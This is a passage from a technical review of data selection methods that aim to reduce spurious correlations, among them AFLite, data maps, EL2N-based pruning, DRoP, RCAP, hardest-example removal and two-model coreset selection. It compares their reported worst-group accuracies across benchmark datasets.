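Reweighting keeps every training example. A more drastic option is to delete the easy ones, which are mostly majority examples, and train in the standard way on the rest. If a subset keeps a share $d$ of the training data and a share $r$ of the minority examples, the proportion of minority examples is multiplied by $r/d$. Minority examples make up 5% of Waterbirds, so a subset with 40% of the images and every minority example would raise their share to 12.5%. Smaller subsets could raise it further, but training on very few difficult examples often produces models that barely work.

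### Adversarial filtering

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples whose labels a simple classifier can predict too reliably. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to build the dataset of the same name, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on other tasks. Its score comes from held-out predictions rather than from the log of a training run, so it is a close relative of the training-dynamics methods. On SNLI, it works as follows:

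1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training set, then set those examples aside for good.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining example into a vector.
3. Train a linear classifier on the vectors of 50,000 random examples and predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct:

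$$\tilde p_i = \frac{\text{correct held-out predictions for example } i}{\text{all held-out predictions for example } i}$$

5. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75, or until the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Repeating the filtering matters because each deletion changes what the next classifiers can learn. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in one pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the filtered data, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

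"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" first tests AFLite on artificial data in which two classes form concentric circles and 75% of the points have extra features that reveal the class. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering removed most of this shortcut and kept the circular pattern. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance, while that of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

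To test on the challenge sets, they trained RoBERTa-large on the 182,000 SNLI pairs left after filtering. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, averaged over five runs.

| How the second sentence reuses the first | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Unbroken string of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
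| Complete grammatical unit | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The gains are large, although the last one varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points). Le Bras and colleagues do not report results on the other half of HANS, so a higher threshold for answering "entails" could again explain part of the gain.

The results on broader tests were mixed. Across seven categories of hand-written diagnostic examples and stress tests, training on the filtered data instead of the full data changed scores by between −2.7 and +2.1 points. On AdversarialNLI, after further fine-tuning on that dataset's training examples, filtering raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, but by only 0.8 and 2.7 points in the other two.

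With images, filtering did not make up for the lost training data. A large classifier trained on all of ImageNet scored 20.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult. It scored 10.4% when trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, only slightly better than when trained on a random 40% (8.5%).

Le Bras and colleagues report in their abstract that model accuracy on SNLI dropped from 92% to 62%. The drop mostly reflects a harder test, not the effect of training on filtered data, because they filtered the evaluation data too. Human accuracy, estimated from the original annotators' labels, also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The annotators therefore disagreed more often about the pairs that AFLite kept, so the filter had probably removed some legitimately easy examples and kept a larger share of doubtful ones.

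### Training on one region of a data map

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared AFLite with selection by training dynamics. For each score, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on only a selected third of the training data. The ambiguous third has the highest variability, and the hard-to-learn third has the lowest confidence. The next table shows results for WinoGrande, averaged over three runs. WSC is an older, separately written set of similar questions.

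| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Most forgotten | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Kept by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hard-to-learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the ambiguous third lowered the WinoGrande score by one point and raised the WSC score by 1.6, a better trade-off than AFLite's, which lost 2.9 points and gained 0.6. WinoGrande's official test data had already been filtered with AFLite, so the first column is not a typical in-distribution test. Selecting examples by forgetting did worse on WSC than selecting them at random, perhaps because few forgetting events occur in short fine-tuning runs.

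Three other datasets showed the same pattern. In QNLI, models decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each cell gives the accuracies from training on all the data, on a random third and on the ambiguous third.

| | Ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.0 / 91.3 / 92.2 | 61.8 / 60.4 / 63.5 |
| MNLI | 90.2 / 89.8 / 90.1 | 65.0 / 64.6 / 66.9 |
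| QNLI | 93.7 / 92.7 / 93.8 | 81.7 / 78.3 / 83.9 |

The gains are about two points each and require almost no extra resources. However, the SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs, and none of the tests isolates a known spurious feature, so it is unclear whether the models relied less on word overlap or negation. Du and colleagues' DeBERTaV3-Large also did no better on AdversarialNLI when trained on its own most variable MNLI examples.

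### Why some easy examples have to stay

Swayamdipta and colleagues then shrank the ambiguous subset of WinoGrande. Training worked well with the most ambiguous 25% of the data or more, but with 17% or less the model did no better than chance, even after several restarts. The model still learned something from random subsets of the same sizes until they shrank to 1%, so the number of examples does not fully explain the failure.

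Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples was enough to make training succeed, and the model then did better on WinoGrande than one trained on a random 17%. Replacing more eventually lowered accuracy again, and on WSC the mixtures only matched the random subset or did worse. The experiment does not show why training on ambiguous examples alone fails. The model may be able to use them only after it has learned the basic task from easier examples, since high variability often means that an example became predictable partway through training. The best mixture is unknown, so a practitioner would have to search for it.

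### Label errors in the hard region

Keeping difficult examples also keeps wrong labels. To see where errors end up on a data map, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training set, all of them easy-to-learn examples. After retraining, these examples had moved towards low confidence, and some towards higher variability. A linear classifier that used only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test. Using only variability, the classifier had an F1 score of 70%.

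On the original labels, the confidence classifier flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples, but 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the existing labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, the shares were 76% and 4%.

This may be why the ambiguous third did better than the hard-to-learn third on most tests. It also means about a quarter of the flagged SNLI pairs had correct labels, and some of those could be minority examples.

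Later researchers have used data maps for other purposes. *Dynamic Skill Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a training scheme that removes suspected errors, keeps ambiguous examples and has GPT-4 write more examples similar to the hard ones. The added examples keep the dataset from shrinking, but the scheme is meant to teach new skills rather than to remove a spurious feature. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compares data written by people with data written by language models. On one emotion-classification task, the data generated by Gemma 27B had no hard-to-learn region. If other generated datasets are similar, a method that keeps hard examples may have few to keep.

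### Ten datasets with known spurious features

None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured it on ten datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured MNIST, MetaShift, CivilComments, MNLI with negation words, a version of NICO++, and three versions of UrbanCars (misleading background, misleading object, or both).

They compared five scores. EL2N, forgetting and uncertainty (the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities) come from a model trained on the dataset. The other two measure how far an example's embedding in a pretrained network is from the centre of its nearest cluster or of its class. They applied five selection policies: keep the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring, those nearest the median, a stratified sample from 50 score ranges, or a random sample. As a benchmark, a sixth policy used the group labels to balance the groups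 as far as possible. They also balanced the classes in every subset as far as the data allowed.

To find out which scores detect minority examples, they ranked the training set by each score and calculated the ranking's average precision. To compute this, they took each minority example, found the share of minority examples among all those ranked at or above it, and averaged these shares. A random ranking has an average precision close to the share of minority examples in the whole training set.

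| | Random ranking | Forgetting | Distance from class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 23.9% | not given |
| UrbanCars, object | 5.0% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| MetaShift | 30.4% | 35.9% | 35.0% |

Forgetting detected minority examples five times as well as chance on Waterbirds but barely better than chance on MetaShift, where it did hardly better than a distance computed without training on the dataset. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem suggests one reason. About 70% of MetaShift's training images are majority examples, so the factor $2\alpha - 1$ is only 0.4, compared with 0.9 on Waterbirds, and majority and minority examples should have more similar losses. EL2N and uncertainty detected minority examples substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison.

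When a score detects minority examples, keeping only the examples it ranks easiest can exclude them. Dharmasiri and colleagues measure the bias of a subset by its highest ratio $B(y,a)$, which was 1.92 in a random 10% of UrbanCars with a misleading object. With two equal classes, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if some value of the spurious feature never occurs in one of the classes. The easiest 10% by EL2N had a ratio of 2.0, so it contained almost no minority examples of at least one kind. The most difficult 10% had a ratio of 1.54, which means that the minority share rose from about 5% to 23% if both classes changed equally.

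### Retraining on 40% of the data

The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of each dataset, selected by EL2N. The last column gives in-distribution accuracy for the random and the difficult subset.

| | Random | Difficult | Easy | Balanced groups | In-distribution, random → difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 | 99.8 → 99.9 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 | 96.6 → 98.0 |
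| UrbanCars, object | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.6 | 86.8 → 89.2 |
| UrbanCars, background | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 90.2 → 90.1 |
| UrbanCars, both | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 50.4 | 96.4 → 97.2 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 | 88.3 → 90.6 |
| NICO++ | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 | 93.9 → 95.8 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 | 88.8 → 84.3 |
| MNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 | 78.8 → 61.5 |
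| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 | 93.4 → 94.9 |

Training on difficult examples gave better results than training on random ones on six datasets, equal results on one and worse results on three. The differences were large on Waterbirds (a gain of 16.4 points) and CelebA (a loss of 20.6 points), but some of the smaller ones may be noise. On MetaShift, the increase from 73.8% to 78.5% would be consistent with a test group of 65 images, in which case it amounts to three images. With 60% of the data, the difficult subset did worse than the random one (70.8% against 75.4%).

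Dharmasiri and colleagues' class balancing may explain the CelebA result. A 40% subset has about 65,000 portraits, so each class should supply about 32,500. But the training set has only about 24,000 blond people, so every 40% subset contains all of them, including all the blond men. The policies therefore differ only in which people without blond hair they keep. The most difficult of these are presumably people whose hair looks almost blond. Training on them would make the model less likely to predict "blond", and accuracy would fall most for blond men, whom it already tends to misclassify. Keeping the easiest ones should make it more likely to predict "blond", and with that subset worst-group accuracy rose to 79.0% while in-distribution accuracy fell to 88.0%. For the same reason, every 40% subset of CivilComments contains all the toxic comments.

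Embedding scores distinguish minority from majority examples less clearly, and Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that they are less likely to worsen the bias. Still, keeping the images closest to their cluster centres gave 37.1% on Waterbirds, far below random selection. Keeping the most distant examples beat random selection on only two of the ten datasets, coloured MNIST and, by 0.4 points, CivilComments.

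### Why small difficult subsets fail

Difficult subsets can collapse when they are small. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy followed by in-distribution accuracy, again with EL2N.

| | Random 5% | Difficult 5% | Random 10% | Difficult 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.7 / 95.3 | 31.9 / 85.2 | 40.5 / 95.3 | 68.5 / 96.7 |
| UrbanCars, object | 44.4 / 75.5 | 27.2 / 59.7 | 48.8 / 75.4 | 53.6 / 83.0 |
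| MetaShift | 55.4 / 85.4 | 6.2 / 33.0 | 58.5 / 88.4 | 11.4 / 42.9 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 / 77.3 | 7.2 / 11.1 | 77.9 / 85.3 | 5.0 / 10.0 |

MetaShift and CivilComments have two classes each, so accuracies this far below 50% mean the models had learned something close to the opposite of the right rule. A small difficult subset consists largely of examples the scoring model got wrong, such as harmless comments that look toxic and toxic ones that look harmless, so the opposite rule fits that subset. BERT failed in a similar way when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it only on its own forgettable examples.

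The collapse happened even though these subsets were the least biased of those selected without group labels. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of group sizes, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars with the same number of examples from each group, varying only which examples they chose. Worst-group accuracy with the most difficult examples was similar to or lower than with random or easy ones.

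On Waterbirds, the damage at moderate sizes must come from the unusual images chosen for the three larger groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images, and a balanced 5% subset would need 60 from each group, so every version includes all 56. If the landbirds are mostly hidden, badly cropped or mislabelled, the subset contains few ordinary landbirds. Balancing the groups therefore helps only if the examples are also typical enough to learn from, which matters for any method that selects minority examples by their difficulty.

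A simple remedy is to leave out the highest-scoring 3% of examples, which are the most likely to be mislabelled or too strange to be useful, and select the next most difficult. The resulting subsets were slightly more biased, but worst-group accuracy improved where the original policy had failed badly. These cases were the subsets containing 2% and 5% of Waterbirds and of UrbanCars with a misleading object, and 2%, 5% and 10% of MetaShift.

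Moving further towards typical examples is riskier. When 10% of Waterbirds was kept, the images nearest the median score gave 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for the most difficult ones. The stratified sample gave 67.4% at that size, and at 5% it did much better than the most difficult images (51.1% against 31.9%).

Dharmasiri and colleagues advise keeping difficult examples only if the subset is large enough to perform at least as well as a random subset of the same size. Without group labels, a practitioner can compare the two only on average accuracy. This comparison would have revealed the collapse in accuracy on MetaShift and CivilComments, but not the harm on CelebA, where in-distribution accuracy rose by 1.5 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 20.6.

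### How discarding data harms some classes

Discarding examples can also harm whole classes, even in a dataset with no obvious spurious feature. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared common selection methods by their accuracy on the worst class. On CIFAR-100, a score similar to variability gave arguably the best average accuracy with one network. But when only 10% of the data was kept, it deleted some classes entirely, and it tended to delete more from classes that were already difficult. Forgetting and EL2N were less harmful, though they improved the worst class only slightly, if at all. *UNSEEN* (2025) also reports that differences in accuracy between classes grow quickly as an entropy-based method discards more data.

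DRoP, short for distributionally robust pruning, decides how many examples to keep from each class but not which ones. It first trains a model on all the data and measures its accuracy $r_k$ on validation examples of each class $k$. If $N_k$ is the size of the class, $N$ the size of the dataset and $d$ the share to keep overall, the share to keep from class $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k)$$

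For example, if two classes of 500 images have accuracies of 90% and 70%, and half of the data is kept, then $Z = 0.2$, and DRoP keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the others. Within each class, it chooses images at random.

A simple model shows why deleting examples at random can work better than deleting the easiest ones. Suppose each example is a single number and the classifier predicts class 1 above some threshold. Class 0 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and class 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal class sizes, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1. Deleting a random half of class 0 moves the threshold so that both error rates are 9.1%, the lowest error rate possible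 for the worst class.

Deleting the most typical examples, those close to the mean of their class, also removes more examples from class 0. But the best threshold does not move, because in this model it depends on the balance of examples near the boundary, and deleting easy examples leaves all of those in place.

When Vysogorets and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-100 with DRoP, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. Keeping all the data and weighting the loss by the class error rates DRoP uses raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points.

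On Waterbirds, DRoP improved worst-group accuracy to about the level of Just Train Twice and similar methods. But when 40% or less of the data was kept, in-distribution accuracy fell sharply because the subsets had become skewed towards the minority groups. Random deletion within each type of bird could not cause this skew, so the quotas appear to have applied to the four groups, which would require group labels. Vysogorets and colleagues acknowledge that they had only begun to study spurious correlations.

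*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) sets new class quotas after every epoch, so an example left out of one epoch can return in a later one. The number of examples kept from class $j$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n_j E_j}$, where $n_j$ is the size of the class and $E_j$ is its total loss in the previous epoch. Unlike DRoP, RCAP favours high-loss examples within a class. To avoid repeatedly choosing mislabelled examples, it caps each example's loss at the highest loss that its class had before training began.

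Hassan and colleagues tested RCAP on six datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and report higher worst-group accuracy than existing selection methods at every subset size. On imbalanced datasets, they report that training on 10% of the data improves on full training by more than one point. The quotas need only class labels, so RCAP can help minority examples within a class only through their high losses. The cap can also limit how often RCAP selects the minority examples that the network gets most wrong.

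## Discarding the hardest examples instead

Training on only the difficult examples gave mixed results. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) instead recommend discarding examples whose core feature is hard to learn. They argue that a network learns a spurious feature mainly from these examples. Whether discarding them helps depends on how strongly the spurious feature affects the difficulty scores.

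### Which examples teach the spurious feature

Mulchandani and Kim first trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and computed each image's EL2N score after 10 of 160 epochs. The images had no added spurious feature, so the scores measured how hard the core feature was to learn. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images of one class, either the easiest or the hardest, and trained a new network. To test it, they drew the same line on every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

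The 100 images were 2% of their class and 0.2% of the training set. The network misclassified almost all the test images that had the line when the 100 images were the hardest ones, and almost none when they were the easiest. With the easiest images, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped, while with the hardest images its reliance stayed the same or grew. The researchers also tried groups of 100 images between these extremes, and the errors increased faster and faster as the images became harder.

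How strongly each example pulls on the weights helps explain the difference. Suppose that, using only the core feature, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99% for easy images and 10% for hard ones. Each easy image then has a pull of 0.01 (one minus that probability) and each hard image 0.9, so a hard image pulls the network towards using the line 90 times as strongly. No training image of the second class has the line, so nothing counteracts this pull.

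A test on MNLI gave a similar result. Mulchandani and Kim removed every sentence pair with a negation word, which left 191,504 pairs, and added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions. They then added "never" to test pairs from the other two classes and measured accuracy on them.

| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
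| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

The hardest contradictions lowered accuracy far more, but the easiest ones still lowered it by 12 points. Mulchandani and Kim therefore go too far in concluding that examples with easy core features do not contribute to spurious correlations.

Label errors, which often have the highest EL2N scores, may explain part of the effect. If an annotator marked an entailment as a contradiction, the added "never" would be the only thing in the pair that predicts the given label. Mulchandani and Kim did not separate such errors from correctly labelled examples with a difficult core feature.

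### Strong and weak spurious features

Their recommendation depends on whether a dataset falls in what they call the identifiable or the unidentifiable regime. In the identifiable regime, which Waterbirds typifies, the spurious feature is strong enough that examples with it look easy, so minority examples stand out by their high losses. Most of the methods covered so far rely on this.

In the second regime, the feature is too weak to have much effect on the difficulty scores. Mulchandani and Kim built an example from CelebA in which the network has to tell men from women, and only men wear glasses in the training set. If only 10% of the men wear glasses and there are equal numbers of men and women, a rule that answers "man" for glasses and "woman" otherwise is right 55% of the time, compared with 95% for a rule based on the background in Waterbirds. The network has to learn other features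 for most faces, and these also work for most men with glasses.

The weak feature can still cause serious errors. In the experiment, adding a small number of men with glasses to the training set greatly lowered accuracy on women with glasses. Glasses are rare in this training set, but only men wear them, so no training example counts against using glasses to predict that someone is a man.

The men with glasses were spread evenly over the difficulty ranking. Mulchandani and Kim also tried the detection step of Just Train Twice, but training accuracy after one or two epochs did not separate the men with glasses from the other examples, even when half of the men wore glasses.

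They compared the two regimes by drawing lines on random CIFAR-10 images. When the line was strong, almost all the images with it were in the easier half of the ranking, and the network misclassified 58.0% of the test images with the line. When the line was weaker, the images with it were spread evenly across the ranking, and the network still misclassified 13.8% of the test images with the line. MNLI is less clear-cut than Waterbirds, with almost half of the examples that have the spurious feature in its easiest quarter and 15% in its hardest.

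### Removing the hardest examples when the feature is weak

Mulchandani and Kim first used their knowledge of who wore glasses to remove only men with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of these men considerably improved accuracy on women with glasses, with no large loss of overall test accuracy. Removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help, because the network still learned the spurious feature from the few that remained.

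A practitioner would not know which examples have the feature. But if these examples are spread evenly over the ranking, the hardest examples of each class will include the hardest ones with the feature. Mulchandani and Kim therefore removed the same share of the hardest images from each class, without using the glasses annotations. This also improved accuracy on women with glasses.

They found a similar result on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes, in which skis and dog sleds often appear with the same snow, trees and hills. After training on 100 photographs of skis and 59 of dog sleds with few of these surroundings, the network misclassified many dog sleds as skis. Removing a small share of the hardest images from each class reduced these errors.

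In the main text, 10% of the men in the CelebA experiment wear glasses, but the appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without, so it is unclear how rare the feature was when the researchers removed images. They describe the method as needing no hyperparameter tuning, but a practitioner still has to decide how many examples to remove, and has no direct way to do so without a test set in which the correlation doesn't hold.

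### The version that needs group labels

Removing the hardest examples from the whole dataset would be harmful when the spurious feature is strong, because many of those examples are from minority groups. For Waterbirds and MNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove the hardest examples only from groups whose spurious feature matches the label, such as landbirds on land. Examples in such a group share the spurious feature, so differences in their difficulty scores mostly reflect the core feature. On Waterbirds, they also removed images to make the two classes the same size.

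The table shows their results and the published results they use for comparison. Deng and colleagues proposed progressive data expansion alongside their theory of feature learning. The means are in-distribution accuracies.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
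| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% | 92.4% | – | – |
| Hardest majority examples removed | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

The gains over standard training are large, but the results do not support the claim of state-of-the-art performance. On Waterbirds, the lead over progressive data expansion is about as large as the variation between runs, and deep feature reweighting did nearly as well while losing much less mean accuracy. Group DRO's Waterbirds result in Liu and colleagues' comparison is also higher than any in this table. On MNLI, group DRO did better than removing examples.

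Removing majority examples also evens out group sizes, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% on Waterbirds by balancing the groups at random. Choosing the hardest examples may therefore add little on this dataset. The evidence that the choice matters is better on MNLI, where Mulchandani and Kim found that removing easy majority examples did not raise worst-group accuracy.

### Scoring the two features separately

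Without group labels, a single difficulty score cannot identify the majority examples whose core features are hard to learn. An unusual landbird on land may have a low loss because of its background, while an ordinary landbird on water has a high loss. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem predicts this effect on early losses, and they propose a selection method that uses separate models to measure the difficulty of the core and spurious features.

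The first model should learn only the spurious feature. It trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after each epoch every example gets a new weight

$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\operatorname{median}_j \ell_j}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is its current loss. An example with a loss of zero has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss has a weight of 0.007. The model thus concentrates on whatever it learned first and almost ignores its errors.

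The second model trains for the usual number of epochs with the first model's log-probabilities added to its raw outputs, so it gains little from also learning the background. Sanh and colleagues used this product-of-experts loss to debias BERT.

Each example has two scores, its average loss in each model:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} \ell\big(y_i, f_{s,t}(x_i)\big), \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \ell\big(y_i, f_{c,t}(x_i)\big)$$

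Here $f_{s,t}$ and $f_{c,t}$ are the first and second models after epoch $t$, and $T_s$ and $T_c$ are their numbers of epochs. A landbird on water should have a high $s_i$, while a bird that is hard to recognise should have a high $c_i$ on any background. The selection works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into two clusters by their loss curves in the first model, giving more influence to examples with a high $s_i$. The high-loss cluster should contain most of the minority examples.
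2. Keep the whole high-loss cluster, or a random part of it if it is larger than the planned coreset.
3. Fill the remaining places from the low-loss cluster. If the coreset is at least 40% of the data, take the examples with the lowest $c_i$, which leaves out those with hard core features. If it is smaller, sort the cluster into 50 bins by $c_i$ and sample equally from each bin.
4. Train a new model on the coreset in the standard way, with balanced classes.

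To check the scores on Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi trained other networks on the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The cosine similarity between the first model's scores and these networks' average losses was 0.82 for backgrounds and 0.57 for birds. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the similarity between those scores and the bird-only losses was 0.92. These values are weaker evidence than correlations of the same size, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a fairly high cosine similarity. They still suggest that the first model mainly responded to the background.

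### Results with 10% of the data

The next table shows worst-group accuracy after training on the selected 10% of each dataset, except for standard training and group DRO, which used all the data. Standard training also balanced the classes. The table includes the reported variation between runs.

| | Standard training | Group DRO | Selected 10% | Gain over standard training | Lead over group DRO |
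|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15 ± 2.26 | 91.40 ± 1.10 | 91.91 ± 0.35 | 10.76 | 0.51 |
| Coloured MNIST | 56.61 ± 3.41 | 58.66 ± 5.46 | 83.37 ± 1.33 | 26.76 | 24.71 |
| MetaShift | 73.15 ± 2.63 | 74.07 ± 2.89 | 79.40 ± 2.23 | 6.25 | 5.33 |
| UrbanCars, background | 66.00 ± 2.80 | 71.33 ± 1.29 | 84.27 ± 1.67 | 18.27 | 12.94 |

The figures for the gains are from the tables in Fazla and Hashemi, because their text gives two different figures for Waterbirds, 11.33 and 10.44 points. The lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is within the reported variation, so the two methods are equally good there. On MetaShift, the lead is slightly larger than the sum of the two reported spreads. The lead is clear on UrbanCars and coloured MNIST.

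However, Group DRO is a weak baseline for coloured MNIST. Standard training with the groups weighted equally reached 81.46% (± 3.33), which is not clearly worse than the selected subset. Deep feature reweighting did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 92.1%. The selection method is still impressive because it came close to or exceeded these results without group labels in the training or validation data. But the researchers took the training settings from earlier studies, and those studies may have used group labels to choose them.

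Most of these results provide little evidence about discarding hard examples, because with a 10% coreset the method samples majority examples of every difficulty level. Coloured MNIST is the only exception, because Fazla and Hashemi turned off the binning for that dataset. On Waterbirds, if the first step worked perfectly, all 240 minority images would go into the coreset of 480, so the result depends mostly on finding the minority examples. A subset chosen with group labels, containing every minority image and random majority images, reached 92.67%. On MetaShift, the minority examples alone can fill the coreset.

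Results for larger coresets are a better test, because at those sizes the method discards the majority examples with the hardest core features. The table compares the method with selecting examples with group labels, which keeps all the minority examples and fills the rest with random majority examples.

| | 40%, random majority | 40%, easiest core features | 60%, random majority | 60%, easiest core features |
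|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.6 ± 2.5 | 88.6 ± 0.6 | 83.5 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.3 |
| Coloured MNIST | 66.0 ± 5.8 | 75.8 ± 8.2 | 54.1 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 1.6 |
| MetaShift | 78.7 ± 1.1 | 82.6 ± 0.7 | 75.2 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 1.6 |
| UrbanCars, background | 76.3 ± 0.8 | 81.9 ± 1.4 | 72.8 ± 1.1 | 80.4 ± 1.1 |

Fazla and Hashemi's method did clearly better on UrbanCars and MetaShift at both sizes and on coloured MNIST at 60%, although it had to find the minority examples without labels. This is good evidence that majority examples with hard core features do more harm than other majority examples. The method showed no clear benefit on Waterbirds.

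The whole procedure takes about twice as much computation as standard training. Scoring the examples takes about 1.1 times as much, and training the final model takes about as much as a normal run because it uses a tenth of the data for ten times as many epochs. Other models can reuse the coreset, however. Coresets chosen with a ResNet also improved three other image architectures, with gains of 8 to 16 points on Waterbirds.

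### What each rule removes

Advice to keep difficult examples conflicts with advice to discard them only if "difficult" refers to the same examples in both. Two invented datasets of 1,000 examples show why it often does not.

The first dataset has a strong spurious feature, with 950 majority examples and 50 minority examples. Of the 100 hardest examples, 40 are minority examples. Removing those 100 leaves only 10 minority examples out of 900, so their share falls from 5% to 1.1% and the spurious correlation becomes stronger.

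In the second dataset, the spurious feature is weak. There are 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the men wear glasses. These 50 are spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, so the hardest tenth of the men includes five of them. Suppose that, before the network has learned to use glasses, each of these five has a pull of 0.9 and each of the other 45 a pull of 0.05. The total pull is then 6.75, of which 4.5 comes from the five hardest. Dividing the total by the number of training examples gives the average pull towards using glasses. The table scales this average so that it equals 1 for the full dataset.

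| Rule | Strong feature: minority share | Weak feature: average pull towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Remove the hardest 10% of each class | 1.1% | 0.37 |
| Remove the easiest 10% of each class | 5.6% | 1.07 |
| Keep only the hardest 40% of each class | 12.5% | 1.94 |

The last row assumes that all 50 minority examples are in the hardest 40%. Each rule reduces reliance on one kind of feature and increases reliance on the other. Keeping difficult examples preserves the evidence against a strong feature, but it also raises the share of examples that teach a weak one. In the weak case, the training set contains no women with glasses, so no selection rule can preserve evidence against using glasses.

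Removing the hardest majority examples avoids the harm in the strong case. If group labels identified the 100 hardest majority examples in the first dataset, removing them would raise the minority share to 5.6% and eliminate the examples that depend most on the spurious feature. Fazla and Hashemi try to do the same without group labels.

That method probably works less well when the spurious feature is weak. The first model's losses would not clearly separate the minority examples, so the high-loss cluster would be mostly images that are difficult for other reasons. The method keeps these images first, including any men with glasses whose faces are hard to classify. The experiments do not test this case, because the spurious feature is strong in all four datasets.

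A practitioner could inspect the hardest examples of each class before choosing which examples to remove. If many of them are correctly labelled and contradict a common feature, removing them would be a mistake. If they are mostly label errors and odd cases, removing them is safer and may also weaken a rare spurious feature that nobody has noticed. Seeing no pattern does not show that the data are free of spurious features, because a weak one is equally common among easy and hard examples. A dataset can also contain both common and rare spurious features, in which case removing the hardest examples would strengthen the common ones and weaken the rare ones.

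### Features learned from a few examples

Even a very rare feature can affect a network. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

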